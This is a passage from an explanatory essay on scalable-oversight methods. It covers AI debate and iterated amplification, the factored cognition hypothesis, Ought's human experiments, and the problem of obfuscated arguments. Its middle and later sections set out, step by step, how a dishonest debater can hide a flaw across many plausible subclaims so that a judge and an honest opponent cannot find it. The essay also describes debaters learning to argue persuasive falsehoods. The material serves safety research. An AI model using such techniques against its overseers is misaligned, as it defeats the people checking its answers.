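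The log file is far outside that range. Suppose the chance that raters call a line harmless drops from 100% to 99.9999% for each of the million lines. The chance that they call all million harmless then falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least 630,000. Debate can settle a fragile question like this with one judgement when people always answer the same way, but it loses that advantage when their answers vary. The constants in the proof are also large. Taken literally, they require about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K is 1.

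### How much of the transcript the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure the judge's work by how many bits the judge has to read from the question or the transcript. They find that this number grows with log n. Here n is the number of bits in the input (the question and any material that comes with it), not the number of steps in the computation or the length of the debate. For a plain-text document of about 20,000 words, n is roughly a million.

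If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions. Covering a million positions takes about 20 bits. Choosing positions at random saves the judge at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that is the best case. In their protocol, the judge reads three bits plus log₂ of the number of steps in the calculation that decides the debate. For a million-bit input, that is about 43 bits if the calculation has n² steps, where n is the input length, and about 63 if it has n³, which are both still tiny numbers.

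Doubly-efficient debate needs a constant number of queries because the count includes only questions to a person. The judge must also read the position of the disputed step, which takes about log T bits. The 2026 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open what happens when their power is limited or when the judge must consult a person's values.

### The cost in human judgements

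Suppose a task takes a million steps and each needs one human judgement. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Human work for one answer | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| People act out the whole HCH tree | 1,000,000 judgements | Every step |
| Amplification without H′ | Splitting one question and combining the subanswers | One question, while trusting X's subanswers |
| Amplification with H′ | None, once H′ has learned from people's examples | Nothing in this answer |
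| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 judgement, if people answer consistently | The step that Bob disputes |
| One model, robust computation, ε = 1% | 200 judgements | Randomly chosen steps |

Amplification without H′ takes about as little work per training question as a debate, but X has to learn the lower levels of the tree from other questions. Splitting the task in half each time gives 20 levels, so if X needed 1,000 worked examples at each level, people would have to provide 20,000.

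The amount of human work doesn't depend on the number of training questions, because a model, H′, learns to predict the person's part. In their toy experiments, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm in place of the person, and H′ needed tens of thousands of examples to learn how to split questions and combine answers. Training also took about twice as much computing per question as ordinary supervised learning, because the system had to generate its own training answers. With real people, the amount of human work would depend on how many examples H′ needs to imitate them and how often it needs new ones as X changes.

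Debate also uses a learned stand-in for the judge, so it needs fewer than one human judgement per debate on average, and the advantage of having H′ is not unique to amplification. The total resources either scheme needs also depend on the number of training rounds, but the theorems about debate count only the judgements in a single round.

### What can be judged and what can be learned

Two examples from the November 2026 paper by Lechner and colleagues show how debaters can fail to learn from a judge who can settle every debate correctly. In the first, Alice answers a single yes-or-no question and gives one of two opening arguments, and Bob replies "yes" or "no". One of the arguments leads the judge to the right verdict whatever Bob says, while the other leads the judge to adopt Bob's reply. The debaters don't know which argument is which.

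The debate can always produce the right result. Alice can defend the right answer with the decisive argument, and Bob can defeat a wrong answer by contradicting it. But suppose Bob's objective is to minimize his worst-case loss. If Alice knew the judge, she could win every round, so all of Bob's strategies have the same worst case, including always agreeing with her. One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If Bob agrees, the judge does too, and Alice has no reason to change. On average, at least a quarter of answers are wrong, however long training lasts.

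If Bob always contradicts Alice instead, she loses with every combination except the right answer and the decisive argument, which she finds after 1.5 failures on average. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring each debater by regret, which for Bob leaves out the rounds he couldn't have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In practice, a Bob rewarded for each win might learn on his own to contradict Alice. The example shows only that the usual objective doesn't guarantee this.

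Regret doesn't solve the problem completely. In the second example, the debaters may face one easy question repeatedly or an endless series of hard ones. On each hard question, Alice has to guess again which of two arguments Bob can't refute, so no strategy guarantees that she loses fewer than half the rounds. If she guesses at random on the easy question, she also loses half the time, which is no worse than the best possible guarantee. She can therefore meet her objective and still be wrong in half of all rounds. Two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rules make at most one mistake.

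Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention, but their cooperating debaters share the goal of answering correctly. The case for debate depends on not having to assume that models have this goal, and training can't reward it directly because the debaters never see the right answers.

The judge's mistakes also do more harm when the learner never sees the answers. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after every round. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a term that becomes small relative to k as k grows. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes when the judge is perfect. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd on these problems. They also give a strategy for cooperating debaters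 that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

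## Do both schemes need questions that break into checkable parts?

The proofs for both schemes start from a question that comes with a tree of subquestions, or from a computation whose steps a person can check one at a time. Counting primes can be broken down this way. It is less clear whether the same is true of the questions people most need help with, such as whether a peace treaty will hold or why an engineering project keeps failing.

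The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking splits into small, mostly independent pieces that people can do. Ought, a research organisation that set out to test it, wanted to give each piece to someone who doesn't know the overall problem (Ought, 2018).

Looking for a house suits the hypothesis well. Suppose someone is open to 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each and cares about ten features, such as safety and price. They could have 60,000 copies of themselves each assess one feature of one neighbourhood. Another 6,000 copies would each form an overall view of one neighbourhood, and 5,999 comparisons would find the best. Each copy can do its part without knowing what the others are doing.

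### What each scheme requires

The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. A tree exists for the question. A person can check every leaf, and can check every answer higher up if the subanswers are right.
2. A person can write the subquestions.
3. A person can do each piece without seeing the rest.

In a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah distinguished between whether a tree of subquestions exists and whether a person can find it. Under weak factored cognition, every question with a correct answer has a tree that a person can verify, and the person never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Under strong factored cognition, a person can either answer any given question directly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly.

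Amplification relies on the strong version, because X learns from what H produces by splitting questions and combining the answers. Debate needs only the weak version, if the debaters can find the tree of subquestions. According to Shah, debate assumes less about people than amplification does, but more about the models.

In principle, copies of H that don't know the right split could try many, but the tree then grows quickly. A tree with two subquestions per question and four levels has 16 leaves. If every copy tries ten splits, each question leads to 20 subquestions and the tree has 160,000 leaves. H can also ask X for subquestions, but an X that learned by imitating people will mostly suggest what people would have asked.

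| Requirement | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable tree exists | Needed | Needed, and the tree can't be deeper than the debate is long |
| A person can write the subquestions | Needed, unless X supplies good ones | Not needed, because the debaters write them |
| A person can do each piece without the whole context | Needed for every question in the tree | Needed only for the judge, who usually sees the whole path |

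Shah's argument that an honest debater always wins assumes that the debate can go on until it reaches a leaf of the question's tree. If the debate stops after N rounds, the argument requires every question to have a tree at most N levels deep, which Shah thought was presumably false. In practice, it matters how many of the questions people care about have such a tree.

### Ought's experiments with people

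In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a test that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Volunteers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both mathematics and code. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The chain ended when the website accepted an answer.

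The 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relay teams averaged 72 minutes. But many chains stopped early, and only 25 had more than five players.

The longest chain, with 41 players, failed because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts led to an answer off by only about one hundred-millionth. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

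Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when players are new to it. They had no proper comparison group, and practice might have helped. A relay also differs from a question tree, because no player could send a subquestion to a helper and use the reply, and each player inherited all the earlier players' notes. The experiment does show how hard it is to pass on context. People could do small pieces of work that someone had defined well, but few players managed to define such pieces under time pressure.

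In a second experiment by Ought (2020), participants did not have to do that job. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then wrote subclaims and supported each with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined each step. Participants saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they judged any step in the tree to be weak, the method rejected the whole claim.

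Ought analysed 49 reviews and 2,722 judgements. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method at its best settings accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings did much worse. At one of them, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was wrong on 21 of the 49 reviews.

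Some of the mistakes happened because the evidence was scattered over a text of up to 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal was a quotation of about 200. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that one of them had finished college and that the words were insults. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation gives the same impression.

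Participants also failed to notice when evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because no quotation from the review states it.

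These results are closer to a test of debate than the relay was, since experts who knew the whole text wrote the trees. They still understate what debate could do, because a debater can explain in its own words why a quotation misleads or which link is missing, and a debate judge normally reads the entire exchange. Ought expected deeper trees and written rebuttals to help, but hadn't tried them.

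### The objection from companies

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided attack on the idea, which he calls problem factorisation. He describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asks why anyone would expect it to work. In his view, most people in real bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but the organisations are still bad at solving problems because coordination is difficult. He thought anyone with experience of a medium-sized company would have predicted that the relay would fail.

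One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve this problem.

An engineer in the same discussion gave a reason from his experience with hardware teams, where ten people could design a better product than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes the customer actually needed something slightly different. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed, because nobody would have understood enough to notice these solutions. In the house search, by contrast, what one copy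 learns about schools in one city doesn't change what another copy should check in the next.

Wei Dai replied that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to people's differing interests. Copies of one person share the same interests, so the evidence from companies may not apply to them. Wentworth answered that he had seen serious coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe. They saved most of that time when they began to charge each person a fee in proportion to the risk they took. Even with good intentions, they had found it hard to learn how much a restriction burdened someone else.

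Shah pointed to other differences between a tree of model copies and a company. If every worker is a copy of the same model, designers can develop an elaborate way of working once and every copy will know it, while a company has to train each employee. A tree can also be much larger, since 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies. Wentworth accepted the point about shared training, but said it meant researchers should make testing such methods with people a high priority. He rejected the point about scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

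Before anyone played the relay, Shah also predicted that it would go badly. On the hard puzzle its inventor first suggested, he expected it to be more than 50 times slower than one person working alone, because it is hard to explain a half-finished idea even to a copy of yourself. He would have been much more hopeful with 30 minutes per person. The failure of ten-minute relays is therefore weak evidence about trees whose workers have an hour or are models that read ten pages in seconds.

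Both sides agree that some work divides well, as in production lines and competitive markets. Wentworth claims that alignment methods need nearly every problem to divide, including all the subproblems, and that a single problem that doesn't can spoil the result. That standard suits a scheme whose users want to trust it on any question. A scheme can still be useful on the questions that divide, if its users can tell which those are.

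Wentworth also aimed his criticism at debate, but much of it concerns workers who each know only a fragment of the problem. Alice and Bob both know the entire case, so they lose nothing by passing messages. The contract example still applies, with the debaters in the lawyer's role and the judge in the owner's. A judge who can't say precisely what the business wants may approve the wrong clause even after an honest debate.

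### Demski's argument for debate without decomposition

In his essay, Demski defends debate even for questions that may have no checkable tree. He doubted that HCH was a good standard for answers and wanted a case for debate that didn't depend on it. He begins with Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that "indescribable hellworlds" don't exist, meaning that if an outcome is terrible by a person's own values, someone could always explain to that person why.

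Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. Training a model to produce defeaters isn't enough, because the model could learn to write clever objections to good proposals. He therefore also assumes that every bad objection has a defeater, as does every bad reply to that objection.

In Demski's version of the game, the judge scores each turn instead of the whole debate. Suppose someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a building that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to want doughnuts. Bob concedes. Whenever a statement seems to defeat the one before it, its speaker gains one point and the other player loses two. A player loses no points for conceding.

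The points are unequal so that a beaten player will concede. If Bob lies, he gains a point immediately, but if the debate continues, Alice exposes the lie and he takes a penalty. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn. With a penalty of one point, the lie is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so Bob gains by lying. With a penalty of two, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so he does better to concede.

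This argument doesn't need a tree that proves the answer, only a judge who can assess one objection at a time. But debate is less powerful with this kind of judge. In the debate about primes, the judge accepts Alice's count for half of the range because Bob chose not to dispute it. Demski thought it would be strange for a person to do this, and his judge instead weighs each claim on its merits. He estimates that debate then reaches roughly NP instead of PSPACE, with the later rounds protecting the judge from being fooled.

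Shah's main objection was that good arguments may have convincing replies too. If every statement, true or false, has a reply that persuades the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski agreed and thought a clever enough opponent could probably find a persuasive reply to anything. He hoped only that honest replies would be easier to find.

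The unequal points also create a problem. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. If Bob exposes it, he gains one point, but he then loses two if Alice gives a persuasive false reply. He should therefore speak up only if he thinks the chance of such a reply is below one half. Otherwise he concedes, and the lie stands. Demski had no argument that the chance would be that low. He withdrew his case for the unequal points, saying that it needed odd assumptions under which debate in general looked hopeless.

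Demski's central claim, that debate doesn't need factored cognition, held up better. Shah had argued that Demski's premises imply the weak version of factored cognition, because the objections and replies themselves form a tree. Demski replied that the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates has a true answer, but nobody has an argument for it. His premises are about explaining flaws, so they don't imply that every true answer has a proof. Shah eventually accepted that they don't imply weak factored cognition.

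Demski's argument still requires checkable pieces of another kind, because the debaters must be able to find an explanation of a flaw that fits into statements the judge can follow. In the film experiment, the false claim about high-school activists had a defeater, but a judge needed the overall impression of a long review to appreciate it. Demski assumes that bad answers have visible faults, rather than that good answers have proofs. This is easier to believe about plans that would harm someone than about errors in a long calculation. It is also a weaker guarantee, since debate could protect against bad answers and still might not reach good ones.

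### Can people redo any computation in steps they can check?

Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more general argument that checkable steps exist. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. An AI system's work and human judgement are both computations, so if the thesis is true, a version of the AI's work in human-sized steps always exists and is only polynomially longer. Quantum computers are the usual suspected exception, but today's models run on ordinary chips.

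For a neural network, one such version is a record of the additions and multiplications that produce its answer, each of which a person can check. But a correct record shows only that the model answers "no break-in"; it doesn't establish whether there was one. A useful version has to contain reasons that bear on the question, and the model may have drawn those from its training. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, a model learns very efficient shortcuts from its training data, and the human-checkable version is as long as the entire dataset.

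They accept that a polynomial slowdown can still be far too large. Suppose a model reaches its answer in a million steps:

| Length of the human-checkable version | Steps | Time to write it at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the model's steps | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Cube | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Hundredth power | 10⁶⁰⁰ | Never |

In a doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to write out all of these steps. Even for a model that took two steps, the hundredth power would require about 10³⁰ steps (2¹⁰⁰).

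Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, give a reason to expect smaller powers. They defend polynomial time as the right definition of practical computation. Most problems of real interest turn out to have low powers. Problems that need very high powers exist, but theorists construct them to prove a point. One of the paper's examples is linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits. The first polynomial method took time proportional to n⁴ multiplied by the number of digits in the input, and later methods brought the power down to about 2.38. With a million variables, the power of n falls from 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10¹⁴.

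This evidence is about how fast the best known algorithms solve well-defined problems after decades of research. Translating a network's shortcut into steps a person understands is a different task, and it could take a lot of work even when the original problem is easy. Ladha and colleagues also describe their argument as empirical, so it can't rule out a bad case.

A recursive debate could avoid writing out most of the long computation by using the model's short one to choose which part to expand. Alice writes out only the model's own million steps. Bob disputes one, and Alice expands it into a million human-sized steps, so she writes two million steps instead of 10¹². With a third level, she writes three million instead of 10¹⁸. If this worked, large powers would matter much less. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that existing recursive protocols let a dishonest debater hide an error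 among the subproblems, and *Debate update* describes the same weakness as a possible limit on amplification too.

### Weighing evidence and unfamiliar concepts

Some judgements rest on many weak clues. If 100 independent clues each raise the odds of a claim by 10%, together they turn even odds into about 14,000 to 1 (1.1¹⁰⁰). In theory this judgement splits perfectly, with one clue at each leaf and a multiplication at the top. But few people can tell a clue that raises the odds by 10% from one that raises them by 5%, and 100 of the weaker clues give only about 130 to 1. A person who rounds each clue down to "no real evidence" is left with no evidence for the claim. A rule that rejects a claim if any step looks weak, like the one in Ought's second experiment, does even worse, because every clue looks weak.

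Models are likely to know many things in this way. A model that has read millions of sentences in a language may know that a translation sounds wrong without having a rule to cite. It can honestly say that it learned this from many examples, but a judge who doesn't speak the language can't check that by looking at one of them. Debate can sometimes test such a claim, for example by asking the model to assess sentences whose translations the judge already trusts. The results are evidence of how reliable the model is on similar sentences, but they are weaker support than a tree of checkable claims about the disputed sentence.

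Other judgements depend on concepts the judge lacks. Ought discussed having people with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them had read. Participants could ask each other for definitions, but a definition in a short message is a poor substitute for working through five chapters. Shah didn't expect a small group to succeed. He thought it would take much larger trees, with software to split the questions automatically and reuse strategies that had worked before.

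Debate has an advantage here because the judge examines only one path. If a question has 1,000 leaves and people have 100 hours for it, each leaf of a full tree gets six minutes, while a debate judge could spend all 100 hours learning what one disputed step means. That may be enough for a difficult point of law. The extra time won't help if the concept takes years to learn or nobody has it yet. Shah also set aside questions that a model might answer but never be able to justify to a person, such as what it is like for the model to experience red.

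### Does a distilled model escape the limit?

The pieces don't need to be as independent as they did in the relay, because the finished X doesn't have to follow the tree. Relay players had to read everything they needed in ten minutes, whereas copies of X share whatever training has stored in their weights. If X has learned the textbook, the message needs to include only the details of the present question, not the definitions. A question that no group of beginners could split may be easy for H to split with a well-trained X.

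But even with distillation, X depends on H's ability to split questions and combine answers, because X's training targets come from that process. Suppose X reads a whole film review and correctly concludes that the critic loved the film. H asks for short quotations, finds nothing clearly positive and concludes the opposite. Supervised training then moves X towards H's wrong answer. H could instead accept X's overall impression, but then the training target is X's own answer, so training corrects nothing. X may still be better than the tree on questions that training didn't cover, but nobody would have a reason to rely on it there, since the argument for trusting X was that it learned to match H's careful work.

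Training the model by debate has the same effect. Alice may see the right answer at a glance and choose her words by an intuition she couldn't break into steps, but she earns a reward only if the judge accepts what she says. If the true answer rests on an impression of the whole and the false one has a tidy three-part argument, the judge may well prefer the false one, and both debaters will learn to argue for it.

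## What if neither side can find the flawed part?

Even if a person can check any step of an argument, somebody has to pick which step to check. Debate gives this job to Bob, and it works best when he knows where the flaw is. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is an error, but neither can feasibly find the step that contains it.

### How the problem appeared

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the problem in December 2020, in *Debate update*. Their team had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. One question was about how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. Others were about a circular train track and a ball on a string.

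The online workers who judged at first were often inattentive, so the team began to accept only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Another person, who never saw the debate, answered questions from the debaters about what the problem meant, so that the debaters would argue about physics rather than definitions.

By then the team had changed the rules to stop several kinds of cheating, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions. But they found no rule to stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument in which nearly every step was right. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question the team had been studying.

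The evidence was informal. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at writing them with practice. They hadn't shown this in a proper experiment or systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws.

### Building an argument that hides its flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe the method roughly as follows:

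1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

They also give a version in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of her claims is false, but neither debater knows which. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

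Alice defends "A" with another uncertain statement, B. She claims "if B, then A", and also that this conditional, if true, implies A. She defends "if A, then F" with a third statement, C, in the same way. She now has four claims, and again exactly one is false:

| What happens to be true | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
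| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice doesn't need to know which one it is, so she can make the argument with very little effort. Bob has to guess at every split, so he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

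The physics arguments used ordinary sentences instead of logical formulas but had a similar structure. In one, the wrong answer "It speeds up" rests on a "yes" to each of two subquestions, and those answers rest on further subquestions. At the early splits, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano knew no easy way to find it without reading the whole tree.

### Why "there is an error somewhere" is not enough

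Against an argument like this, the honest debater can only say that some step must be wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that a number like this has factors without revealing them.

The honest debater argues that, according to the test, RSA-2048 has factors, and that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factors to know which. The dishonest debater replies that there must also be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test is reliable.

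The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases:

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its author | "Every step holds" | "Every step holds" |
| The opponent | "Some step is wrong, but I can't find it" | "Some step is wrong, but I can't find it" |
| A randomly chosen step | Always right | Almost always right |

If an obfuscated argument has 1,024 steps and one error, the judge has to check about 970 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, and a judge able to check that many steps doesn't need a debate.

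RSA-2048 is a fairly easy case because the two arguments look different. A mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a secret factor, so the honest debater could point out that the opponent should have found a mistake by now. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the honest ones were also long and fragile. An expert may solve a problem quickly by intuition, then need dozens of steps to justify the answer to someone without that intuition. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaves, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

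The team's rules for choosing a branch become less effective. A debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If they know where the flaw is, they reach it and regain the lost points, while a liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw. But the same thing happens to an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument.

Another idea is to debate whether the argument is obfuscated. The team considered this the obvious next step, but feared that an honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist might say only that one approach feels messy and another clean, and a judge can't check an intuition that comes from years of solving problems.

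One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each can quote the other's. The team thought this was close to how people would run debate in practice, but it works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for PSPACE or NEXP, but they conclude that if the debaters have polynomial computing time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is like NP, except that the person checking the proof may also make random choices.

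### Recursive debate between limited models

*Debate update* relies on examples, while *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) models the same failure formally, using two oracles. One represents human judgement. The other represents the shortcuts that an AI system has learned, and can answer more questions. Either may reply "I don't know". A person can't judge a shortcut directly, but a longer program that uses only human judgement can reproduce any answer the shortcut gives.

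In the simplest recursive debate, Alice writes out only the short computation and then expands the one step that Bob disputes. Bob then disputes one step of that expansion, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to a person. If the short computation has 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000, Alice writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

This fails at Bob's first choice because Alice can include questions that the shortcuts can't answer. If she has to defend the claim that a number like RSA-2048 is prime, she can divide the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals and write "no factor here" for each. At most two of these answers are wrong. Bob can learn from the fast test that the number has factors, but he can't tell which intervals to attack because the shortcut oracle returns "I don't know" for all of them. If he picks one at random, he has at most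 a 2 in 1,000 chance of finding a wrong answer. To be certain, he has to expand all 1,000 intervals, which again takes the million steps. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem only because Alice writes out every human-checkable step from the start.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer and she doesn't, so he can expose her if she claims to know. This works only if Bob can make up questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers he already knows.

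Multiplying primes works because Bob starts from the solution, but he can't do this for some problems. Solving a proof-of-work puzzle means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a rare kind of output, and the only known way to produce a solved puzzle is to solve it. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy of Alice could simply say "I don't know". That would count against her only if Bob's question were as hard as the original, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no useful way to state that condition formally.

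### The same breakdown in amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments "might be an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". In the discussion under *Debate update*, the team described amplification's version of the problem as a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Nobody has to intend it. Suppose that H gets the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime:

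1. H asks one copy of X whether there is a factor in the lower half of the range, and another copy whether there is one in the upper half.
2. X has trained on many questions about smaller intervals. Almost none contained a factor, so X has learned to answer "no".
3. H receives two confident "no" answers and correctly combines them into "RSA-2048 is prime".
4. Distillation trains X to give that answer directly.

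The factors lie among more than 10³⁰⁰ possible positions, so training will never sample the interval that would correct X. H has split the question and combined the answers correctly, and every small interval that H checks contains no factor. If X had learned from other data to recognise numbers that aren't prime, the fourth step would train it to give the wrong answer here.

H could instead have asked what result the fast test gives and whether the test is reliable, and would then have reached the right answer. But both routes may look to H like sensible splits with confident replies. The team argued that people can't always tell such trees apart without fully expanding them.

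Amplification is less likely than debate to produce these splits. Debate rewards Alice for finding splits that Bob can't attack, so training searches for them, whereas in supervised amplification they turn up by accident. Reward-based amplification lies somewhere in between, because X learns to give whatever answers H approves of, including answers that H approves only because X's subanswers are wrong.

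On the other hand, Bob at least tells the judge that the conclusion is false, while in amplification nobody tells H this. H could ask X the same question in two ways and notice that the answers conflict, but would then have to choose between two long arguments, as the judge in a debate does.

### How much does it matter?

Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, agreed that the problem affects amplification too. If H happens to use an obfuscated split, amplification reaches the wrong answer. He wasn't sure this would happen much in practice, and he thought the techniques researchers use to make models robust might be enough to deal with it. He didn't say which techniques, and said he was very confused about how the two problems interact.

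Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wasn't too discouraged either. The physics problems were hard enough to confuse people with doctorates in physics, and someone who can solve such a problem one way often can't assess a different approach, so he thought the experiments were little evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. He also thought experts might have learned to refute the misleading arguments with a few weeks of practice. The debaters couldn't test predictions, which is how scientists settle many disputes that argument alone can't. Ngo also thought that Barnes and Christiano expected too much of debate. They wanted it to reveal everything a model knows, while he thought a method that reliably revealed part of it would be useful.

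Barnes's own experience partly supports the point about expertise. She told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that an argument looked fishy, because she knows that arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. However, practice would help Alice as well as Bob. Alice's method needs only subclaims that neither debater is sure about, and better-informed debaters would still be unsure about some questions.

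It is also unclear how often a flaw can be hidden well. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy in factoring but may often be difficult elsewhere. The reply was that weaker versions are common. Whenever the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up something better. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more computing time. Factoring is different because partial work doesn't bring Bob noticeably closer to the answer.

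Barnes concluded that debate needed to be paired with another method for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. One candidate is imitative generalisation, which she explains with photos of dogs. Every husky in the training photos stands in snow, so a model may learn that snow means husky. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written instructions that help people who know nothing about breeds label the training photos correctly. The people also judge beforehand how plausible the instructions are. "Snow means husky" fits the photos but seems implausible, so the search picks "fluffy and wolf-like". The people then use the instructions to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate them. Amplification or debate would help when the instructions are too long for one person to read. Debaters could then appeal to a tested rule without going back through all the training data. Barnes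 knew of no practical version, because the instructions would have to be as easy to train as a neural network and still make sense to people.

### Making Bob estimate instead of attack

Prover-estimator debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in June 2025, was the first fix to debate itself. In it, Bob only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. Suppose Alice claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor, but exactly one does. Bob can't find it, so he gives her claim about each interval a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find it either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little.

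These small doubts also affect an honest Alice, so her argument must be stable. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer all her own subquestions, she comes out ahead against any Bob. If she lies, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her expected reward, averaged over many questions, close to zero. This second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability can make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one.

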